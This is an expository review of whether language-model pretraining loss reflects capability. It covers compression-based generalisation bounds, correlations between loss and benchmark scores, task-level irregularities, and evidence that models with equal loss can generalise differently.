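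Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a prequential code can be short only if earlier data helps predict later data. They compressed the labels of a collection of handwritten digits to about 2% of their original length with a network that later classified 99.5% of test images correctly. Yang and colleagues found that the excess over the final model's code length, the 11 bits in the example, correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. They used image classifiers, so it is unclear how well the result holds for language models. If a passage occurs twice in the data, the second copy takes few bits to encode because the model has stored the first, so a short code does not prove that the model learned anything more general than that passage.

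### What the bounds guarantee

A generalisation bound turns the counting argument into a ceiling on the loss a model will have on new data. In its simplest form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of independent training examples and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss on an example. P is the model's prior probability, fixed before seeing the data. If a model compresses to C bits, P is roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P) is about 0.69 × C. Smaller models and more data give a tighter bound. If the bound is above the loss from guessing uniformly at random, researchers call it vacuous.

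Log loss has no maximum, which would make Δ infinite. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved this by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction. They treated each document as one example and assumed documents were independent draws from a common source. An ordinary model the size of the smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out documents, but its bound was 70.76 bits, far above the 15.62 bits of random guessing. To get a bound better than random guessing, they had to train a model with far fewer adjustable numbers. Its bound was 12.12 bits, but the model was too poor to be useful, with a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out documents and often ungrammatical output.

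Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated tokens as the examples instead, because a dataset contains far more tokens than documents. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, they used a new bound that assumes only that each token is a random draw given the text before it, but this bound guarantees less. If the training data contains "After lunch she drank a cup of tea", the bound covers how well the model would do if the writer chose the last word again and perhaps wrote "coffee". It covers the average over all such redraws, but only in contexts already in the data. The paper argues that the guarantee still requires generalisation, because so many different words can follow most contexts that memorising continuations would not be enough.

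This approach gave useful bounds for Meta's Llama 2 models, which write fluently. After compression to about two bits per parameter, the bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger models had lower training loss, but the penalty for their size outweighed this, so a better bound does not show which model is better.

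*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. In its worked example, a model has a training loss of 2 nats per token and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The bound allows a compressed and smoothed version of the model to lose up to about 1.8 nats more per token on redrawn tokens. This raises the perplexity from about 7 in training to a guaranteed ceiling of about 45, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. The bound rules out mere memorisation of the training data, but it still allows the loss to nearly double. The observed gap is usually tiny when training repeats little or no text.

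Finzi and colleagues also used the prequential method to estimate the information in the Pythia models from their training curves. This information grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. Larger models trained on more data therefore contain less information per training token, which implies that their generalisation bounds should keep improving. The training curves show that the models are simpler than their parameter counts suggest, but Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the curves do not explain why.

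A tester with truly unseen documents does not need these bounds, because the average loss on a large random sample gives a much more precise estimate of the loss on further documents from the same source. The theory adds an explanation of why models with billions of parameters do not simply overfit. Like a held-out average, the bounds apply only to text from the same source.

### Storage and recombination

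The claim that low loss reflects something more than familiarity with a source rests on what new text is like. Consider two unfinished sentences:

- "The chemical symbol for tungsten is"
- "Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carla, so the shortest of the three is"

A model must have stored the fact that "W" comes next in the first sentence, because nothing else in the sentence reveals it. The second sentence contains everything needed to work out "Carla", even if the model has never seen these names together before. Ordinary documents require both kinds of prediction. A news report about a court ruling, for example, combines established facts about the law with new people and events. To predict the whole report well, a model seems to need both stored facts and ways to combine them with the text in front of it.

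A model could not achieve low loss through storage alone, even on its training text. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a capacity of 4 bits per parameter, it can store only 0.2 bits per token. At the rate Greene measured for zstd on news, a four-byte token takes about 10 bits. A model can memorise some passages word for word, but most of its success has to come from regularities that many passages share.

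Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a predictor that stores a table of how often each token follows the few tokens before it. With one token of context, the table's bound was 10.5 bits per token. With four tokens it was 22.4 bits, worse than random guessing, because the number of combinations to store grew so quickly. A version of GPT-2 that could see only four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. In another experiment, they trained models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random, then stored the weights with less and less precision. The models lost the random sequences far sooner than the ones with a pattern. This suggests that stored items and learned patterns place different demands on a network, though number sequences are very different from facts and inferences in prose.

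The example about Carla also shows a weakness in the argument. A model could answer correctly by choosing the last name mentioned, without comparing any heights. Low loss on a token that calls for inference is evidence of inference only if no simpler rule predicts the token just as well.

### How much of the loss depends on reasoning?

Even if predicting text perfectly would require reasoning, a large fall in loss might have little to do with better reasoning. Most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted from spelling, grammar, stock phrases and the topic. Suppose that 99 in every 100 tokens are of this kind, with a loss of 2 bits each, and the remaining one requires an inference and has a loss of 3 bits. The average loss is then 2.01 bits per token. Reducing the loss on the ordinary tokens by 5% would lower this average by about 0.10 bits, while predicting every inference token perfectly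 and improving at nothing else would lower it by only 0.03.

The score also gives more weight to some knowledge than to reasoning. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 118 chemical symbols in the tungsten sentence has a loss of 6.9 bits on "W". A model that cannot compare heights, and so assigns equal probability to each of the three names, has a loss of only 1.6 bits on "Carla".

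Several experiments suggest that this imbalance is real. When Lotfi and colleagues gave GPT-2 four tokens of context instead of none, its bound fell from 13.9 to 7.9 bits. Extending the context to 1,024 tokens lowered it by only 0.3 more. These are bounds for a small, old model rather than losses, but they suggest that prediction depends mostly on nearby words. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on worked solutions from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Tokens that marked a turn in the reasoning had losses of 1.53 and 1.78 in the two sets of solutions, well above the overall average for each set. DeepSeek-R1's solutions had the lower average largely because they contained more routine tokens, such as those in "3 + 2 = 5". Yet only a few tokens may determine whether an answer is right. *Enhancing Large Language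 Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) identifies them by replacing one token at a time and checking whether the final answer is still correct. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" did no harm in one example, but replacing "consider" with "break" led to a wrong answer.

Defenders of the score can reply that the easy gains run out. Finzi and colleagues describe a model learning word frequencies and grammar first, then facts and idioms, then more complex patterns. Once the ordinary tokens in the example above reach the minimum loss that the text's unpredictability allows, only the inference is left to improve. A small reduction in an already low loss could then mean more than a large reduction early in training. Consistent with this, *Rho-1* (2024) reports that when a partly trained model continued training on mathematical web pages, 51% of tokens had a low loss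 throughout and only 26% improved notably. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, also found that benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as models compress text better, though a correlation between averages cannot show which tokens are responsible.

The reply is plausible, but Finzi and colleagues offer their progression as a useful story rather than a measurement. Once a model has learned grammar, its remaining loss also doesn't come only from failures of reasoning. Some tokens stay hard to predict because they are close to random, and there are practically endless obscure facts to learn. A strong model can therefore keep lowering its loss by memorising more facts, without getting better at reasoning.

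## How well does loss predict performance on tasks?

A model can lower its loss without reasoning better, so only experiments can show whether lower loss leads to better results on downstream tasks. Downstream tasks are what people ask a model to do after pretraining, such as answering questions or writing code. When models differ widely in strength, their average benchmark scores follow loss closely. Scores on individual tasks follow it less reliably, and changing the training data can change how loss relates to scores.

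### An early warning from speech recognition

Speech researchers encountered this problem in the 1990s. Speech recognisers then combined a model of sounds with a language model, and perplexity was a convenient substitute for word error rate, the number of mistakes per word spoken. But Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, found that perplexity predicted word error poorly across different kinds of language model. Similarly, Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation*, reported that perplexity tracked errors well among simple n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, but poorly among more complicated ones. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards improved language model evaluation measures*, wrote that much recent research had found the link weaker than people once thought.

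The measure that Ito and colleagues proposed to replace perplexity suggests one cause. A recogniser has to choose between candidate words, so the probabilities of the wrong candidates matter too, but perplexity ignores them. Suppose model A gives the right word 20% and the most likely wrong word 10%, while model B gives them 30% and 50%. B has the lower perplexity on this word, but only A ranks the right word first. Ito and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the word in the text and the highest score the model gave any word at that point, which is zero for A. Their measure correlated better with word accuracy than perplexity did.

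### Average scores across 31 models

In 2024 Huang and colleagues tested how well loss predicts task performance, using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks. They divided the benchmarks into three areas and chose recent text to match each one: web pages for knowledge and common sense, Python code from GitHub for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They measured every model's bits-per-character on these texts with the same 1,900-token context window.

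In each area, the correlation between bits-per-character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. It is negative because fewer bits are better. Across all three areas together, the correlation was −0.93, and models' scores typically fell 3.1 percentage points from the fitted line. The relationship was also linear for most individual benchmarks. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and −0.88 for HellaSwag, where most models already scored above 80% and so differed little.

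Loss predicted scores better when the text it was measured on resembled the task. When Huang and colleagues used loss on web pages to predict mathematics scores, or loss on code to predict knowledge scores, the correlation was much weaker. For MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. When models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted the results better than loss on either alone.

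An error of 3.1 points is small compared with the differences between strong and weak models, but not compared with the differences between models with similar scores. Together with the correlation of −0.93, it implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a model that the line predicts will score 10 points higher than another will actually score lower only about one time in a hundred. With a predicted lead of 2 points, it will score lower about one time in three.

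The result is also dated, because its models are from 2023 and early 2024, and it covers only base models. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, on the grounds that weak ones give noisy results, so the line may not hold for abilities that a model has barely begun to acquire. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models seemed to have seen benchmark questions in training. That is a good reason to exclude them, but removing models that lie far from a line also strengthens the correlation.

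### A curve instead of a line for code

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* revisited the coding result with newer models and found no clear correlation between their bits-per-character and their scores on the original three Python benchmarks. The paper attributes this partly to unreliable scores. When asked to write a function, a base model may present the code in an unexpected format or write a placeholder such as "todo". The grading program then finds nothing to run and marks the answer wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem. Other models score higher than their ability warrants because their developers mixed instruction examples into pretraining.

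To put the models on an equal footing, the researchers gave each one a short extra round of training, which they call Format Annealing:

1. They collected coding examples from GitHub and from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They chose material that the models should already have seen in pretraining, so that the extra round would teach them little new about programming.
2. They removed placeholders and rewrote the examples in the format of the benchmarks, which left 4,995 examples.
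3. They trained each model on these for up to four passes. After each pass, they checked how many of its answers to a set of Python problems contained no usable code.
4. They stopped once that share fell to 1%, to change the model as little as possible.

One small model, StarCoder2-3B, went from 136 empty answers to 1. The researchers then tested all the models on generating, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured bits-per-character on GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after removing near-copies of older code.

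The logarithm of the average score now fell on a straight line against bits-per-character, with a correlation of −0.956. In other words,

score = A × exp(−k × bits-per-character)

where A and k are constants fitted to the data. Each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. If saving 0.1 bits raises a score from 20 to 25, the next 0.1 raises it to about 31 and the one after that to about 39. A straight line would give 30 and 35. Over a short stretch the two are hard to tell apart, and the paper suggests that Huang and colleagues saw only the end of the curve. The curve cannot continue for ever either, since no score can exceed 100%.

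The evidence for the curve is weaker than the correlation suggests. The paper reports a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line, but these can't be compared directly because the first is an error in the logarithm of a score and the second is an error in the score itself. The researchers also chose the logarithm after comparing both fits on their data. The fit was worse for individual tasks than for the average, especially for code repair, and it was also worse for the database language SQL. On one benchmark, some Qwen models scored in single digits because they kept writing meaningless text after their answers. The paper concludes that the fit is not yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its bits-per-character.

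### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers cause the same difficulty as in speech recognition. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues analysed this difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A tester usually computes the probability the model gives each option, compares the options, and marks the question right if the correct one has the highest probability. Each step discards information and weakens the statistical relation between performance and scale.

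Take a question with four options, and two versions of a model:

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Bits lost on the correct option | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Correct option's share among the four | 50% | 40% |
| Marked right? | Yes | No |

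The later version has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting how much probability the model will give to a few particular wrong answers, and average loss on ordinary text contains little information about those probabilities.

This is why many researchers now predict the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. The loss changes much more smoothly. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers fell along a regular curve as its loss on general text fell. Anyone who saw only that curve might have credited the model with an ability it did not yet have.

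### Abilities that appear below a loss threshold

On some tasks, scores stay flat at first as loss falls, and then rise. Researchers call the abilities these tasks measure emergent, and originally described them as appearing once models reach a certain size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed instead to call an ability emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher loss don't. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss, which suggests that loss predicts when an ability will appear better than size does.

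The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used, because per-token loss depends on both. It could also be identified only after some models had reached a lower loss. If every model tested so far is above a threshold, their scores don't show where it is or whether there is one.

*Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that part of the suddenness can come from the way a test is scored. If a problem takes ten steps and the answer counts only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. The score seems to jump even though the skill improves steadily. But Du and colleagues still found thresholds when they replaced accuracy with measures that give partial credit,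 so scoring does not explain all of them.

### Single tasks often break the trend

How common are such irregularities? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in a study by Gadre and colleagues, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They looked for tasks on which scores stayed close to the formula

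score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

with a, b and c fitted for each task. The curve for code has the same form, with b equal to zero. A score that obeys the formula becomes a straight line once one plots it against the exponential term, so a researcher can extend it to larger models.

Scores improved in this smooth and predictable way on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models got better, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. The tasks included well-known tests such as HellaSwag and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions.

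This is compatible with the correlations that Huang and colleagues found, because they averaged over benchmarks, which cancels much of the noise in single ones, and excluded weak models, for which many scores stay near chance. The 39% is a count from one set of experiments, so it is not an estimate for tasks in general. Still, it shows that a smooth trend in the average does not guarantee a smooth trend on a particular task.

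The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, two large collections containing web text. With loss measured on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With loss measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed far better, reaching higher scores even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group seemed better.

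Small changes in the experiment also mattered. Ten of the tasks also appear in *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose pretraining data. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of both sets of models on C4 and found different trends on three of the ten. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and then fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments, which offered fewer answer choices per question, but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*. BoolQ showed a visible trend in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but none in *DataDecide*, because the *DataDecide* models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to stand out from the noise. The same can happen whenever someone compares models of similar strength, so a high correlation across weak and strong models does not mean that loss can rank the strong ones.

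### Training data shifts the relation

Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to find which design choices change the relation between loss on general text and loss on tasks. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training. For each setup they fitted a curve of the form

task loss ≈ K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here general loss is the loss on held-out text such as web pages, and task loss is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest values the two losses could reach with that training data, K sets the slope of the curve, and κ sets its bend. The researchers then changed one ingredient and trained new models to see whether they fell on the old curve, which would mean the ingredient affected only how far along the curve a model got, or on a new one, which would mean it had changed the task loss that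 corresponded to a given general loss.

Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicates from the same data moved it slightly. When losses were measured in bits-per-byte, changing the tokenizer usually made only a minor difference. Changing the architecture hardly moved the curve, even between Llama, which is a transformer like most current language models, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect.

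The table shows models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. General loss is the average over five collections of text, and task loss is the average over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Architecture | General loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
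| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same general loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74. The Pile models have the lowest general loss, largely because the Pile is one of the five collections used to measure it, but they do worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and most of its advantage over C4 comes from one benchmark of exam questions, MMLU, on which the FineWeb-Edu Llama model had a loss of 2.24 and the C4 one 5.33. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. So the training data affects both which tasks benefit from a low general loss and how much they benefit.

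Huang and colleagues may have found such a close relation among models that different companies had trained on different data partly because the models varied widely in strength, which can obscure shifts of this kind. It probably also helped that they measured loss on text that matched the tasks. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on coding benchmarks than its loss on web pages suggests, but its loss on code will reflect that training.

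### The perplexity–capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) turned the finding about training data into a working principle they call the perplexity–capability correspondence. Under this principle, models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size, architecture or training settings. Performance on a given task need not improve smoothly as loss falls, and may jump or even decline, but all models trained on the same data should follow the same curve of performance against loss.

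Researchers can compare two architectures without predicting task scores from the unreliable trends on single tasks. If both follow the same curve between loss and task performance, the better architecture is the one that reaches each loss with less computing. *Small-Scale Experiments* applies this to an old question about transformers, whether to normalise before or after each main block of computation. Normalisation keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range. The researchers trained hundreds of small models of each type on FineWeb-Edu. On the tasks they checked, accuracy followed loss along one trend for both types, so they could compare the types by loss alone. Normalising before the block did better over the sizes they tested.

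The evidence for this correspondence is more limited than the claim's wording suggests. The paper mostly assumes it, citing Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured task performance by loss on the correct answers instead of accuracy. The paper's own check used one training collection, models with at most 268 million parameters, and six multiple-choice benchmarks. The match is also only approximate in the table above, where the FineWeb-Edu Mamba model has a slightly higher general loss than its Llama counterpart but a task loss 0.16 lower.

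Even if the correspondence between loss and task performance holds for much larger models, it breaks when the training data changes, according to the 2026 paper. Models from different companies usually have different training data, so equal loss does not imply that they are equally capable.

### Scale improves both

Larger models trained on more text have lower losses and tend to do better on benchmarks. Loss and scores would therefore be correlated even if neither affected the other. For example, if scale has a correlation of −0.97 with loss and 0.97 with scores across some group of models, and nothing else connects loss and scores, then their correlation will be −0.97 × 0.97, or about −0.94.

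A partial correlation removes the part due to scale. Writing L for loss, S for score and Z for scale,

r(L, S given Z) = [r(L, S) − r(L, Z) × r(S, Z)] / √[(1 − r(L, Z)²) × (1 − r(S, Z)²)]

If the observed correlation between loss and scores were −0.95 in this invented case, the partial correlation would be only −0.15. The same effect occurred in a real case, where the near-perfect correlation claimed for the unigram-normalised loss disappeared once Schaeffer and Koyejo removed differences in model size.

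Despite the confound, the correlation can give a rough forecast for the next, larger model of the same kind, provided that scale keeps improving both loss and task performance. But a correlation across finished models cannot justify expecting the usual gain on tasks when someone lowers the loss in another way, such as by changing the data or training for longer.

There is some evidence that loss is more than a stand-in for size. Early attempts to predict task scores directly from parameter count or compute gave noisy results, as Lourie and colleagues recount, and predictions from loss have been more stable. Several studies they cite found that models with equal loss tend to perform alike, even when they differ in size and amount of training data. But loss may predict better only because it combines size and data into one measure of scale. Varying the training settings at a fixed size and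 amount of data is a cleaner test, because loss then changes while scale does not. The random searches in *Small-Scale Experiments* did this for very small models, and scores still tended to follow loss.

Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, also studied different ways of lowering loss separately, but in chemistry. They pretrained models to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. For some tests, they used fine-tuning, which trains the whole model further on the task. For others, they used a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains only a simple linear predictor on its internal representations, to show how useful those representations already are.

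Pretraining loss fell steadily with larger models, more data or longer training, but task performance depended on which of these changed. Larger models mostly did better. Adding data helped at first, but then improved performance little or reduced it somewhat. The test of longer training followed one model with 4.87 million parameters through four passes over its data. Its fine-tuned performance soon levelled off, and its linear-probe performance tended to decline. On 26 of the 36 tasks, lower loss went with worse linear-probe results. Performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass.

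The model's loss on the molecules in the tasks also fell, so unfamiliar molecules do not explain the decline. The model became better at filling in the molecules' missing symbols, but its representations became less useful for predicting their properties. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training fits a model too closely to the pretraining exercise. They also tried two other measures, one based on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights and one on the direction of training updates, but neither reliably predicted the task results.

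These are small models that fill in hidden symbols, so the finding may not carry over to large models that predict the next token. But it casts some doubt on the idea that loss alone determines capability when the data is fixed. If larger models do better on a task and longer training makes them worse at it, a larger model stopped early could do better than a smaller one trained to the end, even if both have the same loss. Researchers can test this in language models by comparing models with the same loss.

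## Can models with equal loss generalise differently?

Loss is an average over tokens, so two models can have the same loss while predicting different tokens well. Even two models that give every token the same probability can compute it differently, and their internal representations may not be equally useful for a later task. Researchers have tested whether these differences matter by comparing what models can do after matching them on loss or controlling for differences in loss.

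### Equal loss at the minimum

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) wanted models whose losses were equal because they were all close to the lowest possible value. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so they generated text from sources with known probabilities, including a random grammar and an existing language model. For the grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They trained models of up to 730 million parameters to fill in a hidden token using the text on both sides, then tested them on related tasks, such as identifying the grammatical category that generated part of a sentence.

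Further training improved accuracy on these tasks even after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models also did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss. In linear-probe tests, the gains from size were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.

The training method mattered too. The table shows linear-probe accuracy on two grammar tasks.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
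|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Adversarial training added an objective meant to damage performance on the tasks while keeping the loss low, so the result is possible but not what a developer would normally get. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss and the worst accuracy.

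These were small models trained on artificial text, and the effects were clearest near the minimum loss. Models trained on real text may never get that close.

### Flatness of the loss surface

Liu and colleagues explained the differences by the shape of the loss surface, which is the loss considered as a function of all the model's weights. At a minimum, the loss can rise steeply or gently as the weights change. For a small change ε to weights θ at a minimum,

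L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ½ εᵀHε

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If ε is random noise with variance σ² in each weight, the average rise in loss is ½σ² × Tr(H). The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and a small trace means a flat minimum. With σ² = 0.01, the loss rises by 0.02 if the trace is 4 and by 0.2 if it is 40.

Training can favour flat minima because each update uses a random batch of text. The text is unpredictable, so different batches keep pushing the weights in different directions even at the minimum. Liu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this noise makes the weights drift among solutions with equal loss towards flatter ones. A larger model can reproduce any solution available to a smaller one, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat.

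The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarially trained one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. But the larger models might have been more accurate for some reason other than flatness.

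O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) report the same confound in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Across nine base models, the correlation between a measure of the trace and answer quality was −0.90, but only about −0.15 after controlling for model size. They also fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion parameters on four business tasks, varying the learning rate (the size of each update) and the batch size. Lower loss went with better answers on those tasks, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88, and flatness added no reliable information.

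Flatness was more informative than loss about abilities outside the fine-tuning task. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned models, one for each combination of the four tasks and two optimizers (the algorithms that update the weights). Scores on a general test of following instructions had a correlation of −0.71 with the trace and −0.36 with loss. Eight models are too few to be conclusive, and they were not matched on pretraining loss. Still, the result is closer to Liu and colleagues' claim, which was about transfer to other tasks.

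### A different optimizer on the same data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, compared larger models trained on a realistic mixture of text, mathematics and code. They focused on how far the trained weights are from the weights that would suit each task best. If d is that distance, then roughly

task loss = lowest task loss nearby + ½ × d² × curvature

A flatter surface or a shorter distance reduces the second term. Weights that minimise the average loss over many sources of text may be far from the best weights for any one source. Chen and colleagues argue that weights close to the minimum for every training source will probably also be close to the minimum for a new task.

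An ordinary optimizer combines the gradients from several batches, all computed at the same weights, and takes one step. Nexus copies the model, updates the copy slightly on each batch in turn, and uses the copy's total change to update the real model. This favours weights at which the gradients from different batches are similar.

With 3 billion parameters, the Nexus model had a pretraining loss of 1.602, compared with 1.606 for a model trained on the same data with AdamW, a standard optimizer. The Nexus model scored 59% on GSM8K, while the AdamW model scored 44%. It also did better on HumanEval, a test of writing code (47% vs. 43%), but worse on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (29.6% vs. 32.8%). Its average over eight benchmarks was 40.3%, compared with 37.1% for the AdamW model. At 1 billion parameters, both models had a loss of 1.826, and the Nexus model's average was only 1.7 points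 higher.

The models had equal loss on text like the training data, but not on other text. The larger Nexus model's loss was 0.012 lower on a separate collection and, on average, 0.032 lower on the benchmarks. In this case, a better choice of test text would have revealed part of the improvement.

### Perplexity and grammar

Models can also differ in their command of grammar in ways that perplexity does not reflect. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained four kinds of neural network and an n-gram model on 1 million to 42 million words of news. They then tested the models, without fine-tuning, on 34 sets of matched sentences.

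One set used sentences beginning "The child kicked in the chaos found". Readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb and stumble at "found". Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" removes the ambiguity, as does writing "who was kicked". To pass, a model had to give "found" a higher probability after either change. Replacing "kicked" also had to raise that probability less when the sentence already included "who was". Random guessing would pass about 25% of items across all the sets.

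When trained on 42 million words, an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had a perplexity of 57.1, compared with 69.6 for a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which learns from sentences together with their parse trees. Yet over all the training sets, the RNNG did clearly better on grammar. The RNNG's perplexity may be somewhat overstated, because Hu and colleagues could sum its probabilities over only a limited number of possible parses.

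Their GPT-2 models had the best perplexity on the larger training sets and the best grammar scores, but these models used a tokenizer built from much more text. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) avoided this problem by using GPT-2's tokenizer for every model. Models trained on the same amount of text had very similar perplexities, but those that also learned to produce parse trees had much better grammar scores. *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) found that, among models trained with parse trees, some with better perplexity had worse grammar scores. Both papers calculated the perplexity of models trained with parse trees using the correct parse of each test sentence, so comparisons with ordinary models are approximate.

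### Depth and new combinations

A deeper transformer has more layers, so it can perform more computation steps in sequence. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) asked whether depth helps models combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Adding layers normally adds parameters, so they made deeper models narrower to keep the totals at 41, 134 or 374 million. They pretrained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas.

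Deeper models usually did better on new combinations, but they also had lower perplexity. To separate the two effects, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in training where it matched a shallow model's final perplexity. The deeper models still did better, up to about six layers, even though they had seen less text. Depth also helped among models with equal loss on familiar examples from the fine-tuning task.

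The comparison at equal perplexity covers only one model size and one task, with a single run for each model. Depth helped mainly with the easier kind of generalisation, such as handling "hedgehog" as an object when the fine-tuning examples had used it only as a subject. Even the largest and deepest models failed systematically on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in the fine-tuning data.

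### Reusing layers

Google researchers found larger differences when they changed how layers relate to one another. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) describes stacking, which trains a shallow model for a while, inserts a copy of its middle layers, and repeats until the model reaches full depth. This made training about a quarter faster. The stacked and ordinary models were trained on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order.

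| Parameters | Training | Loss | Questions from memory | Questions about a passage | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 billion | Stacked | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion | Ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2 billion | Stacked | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
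| 8 billion | Stacked | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

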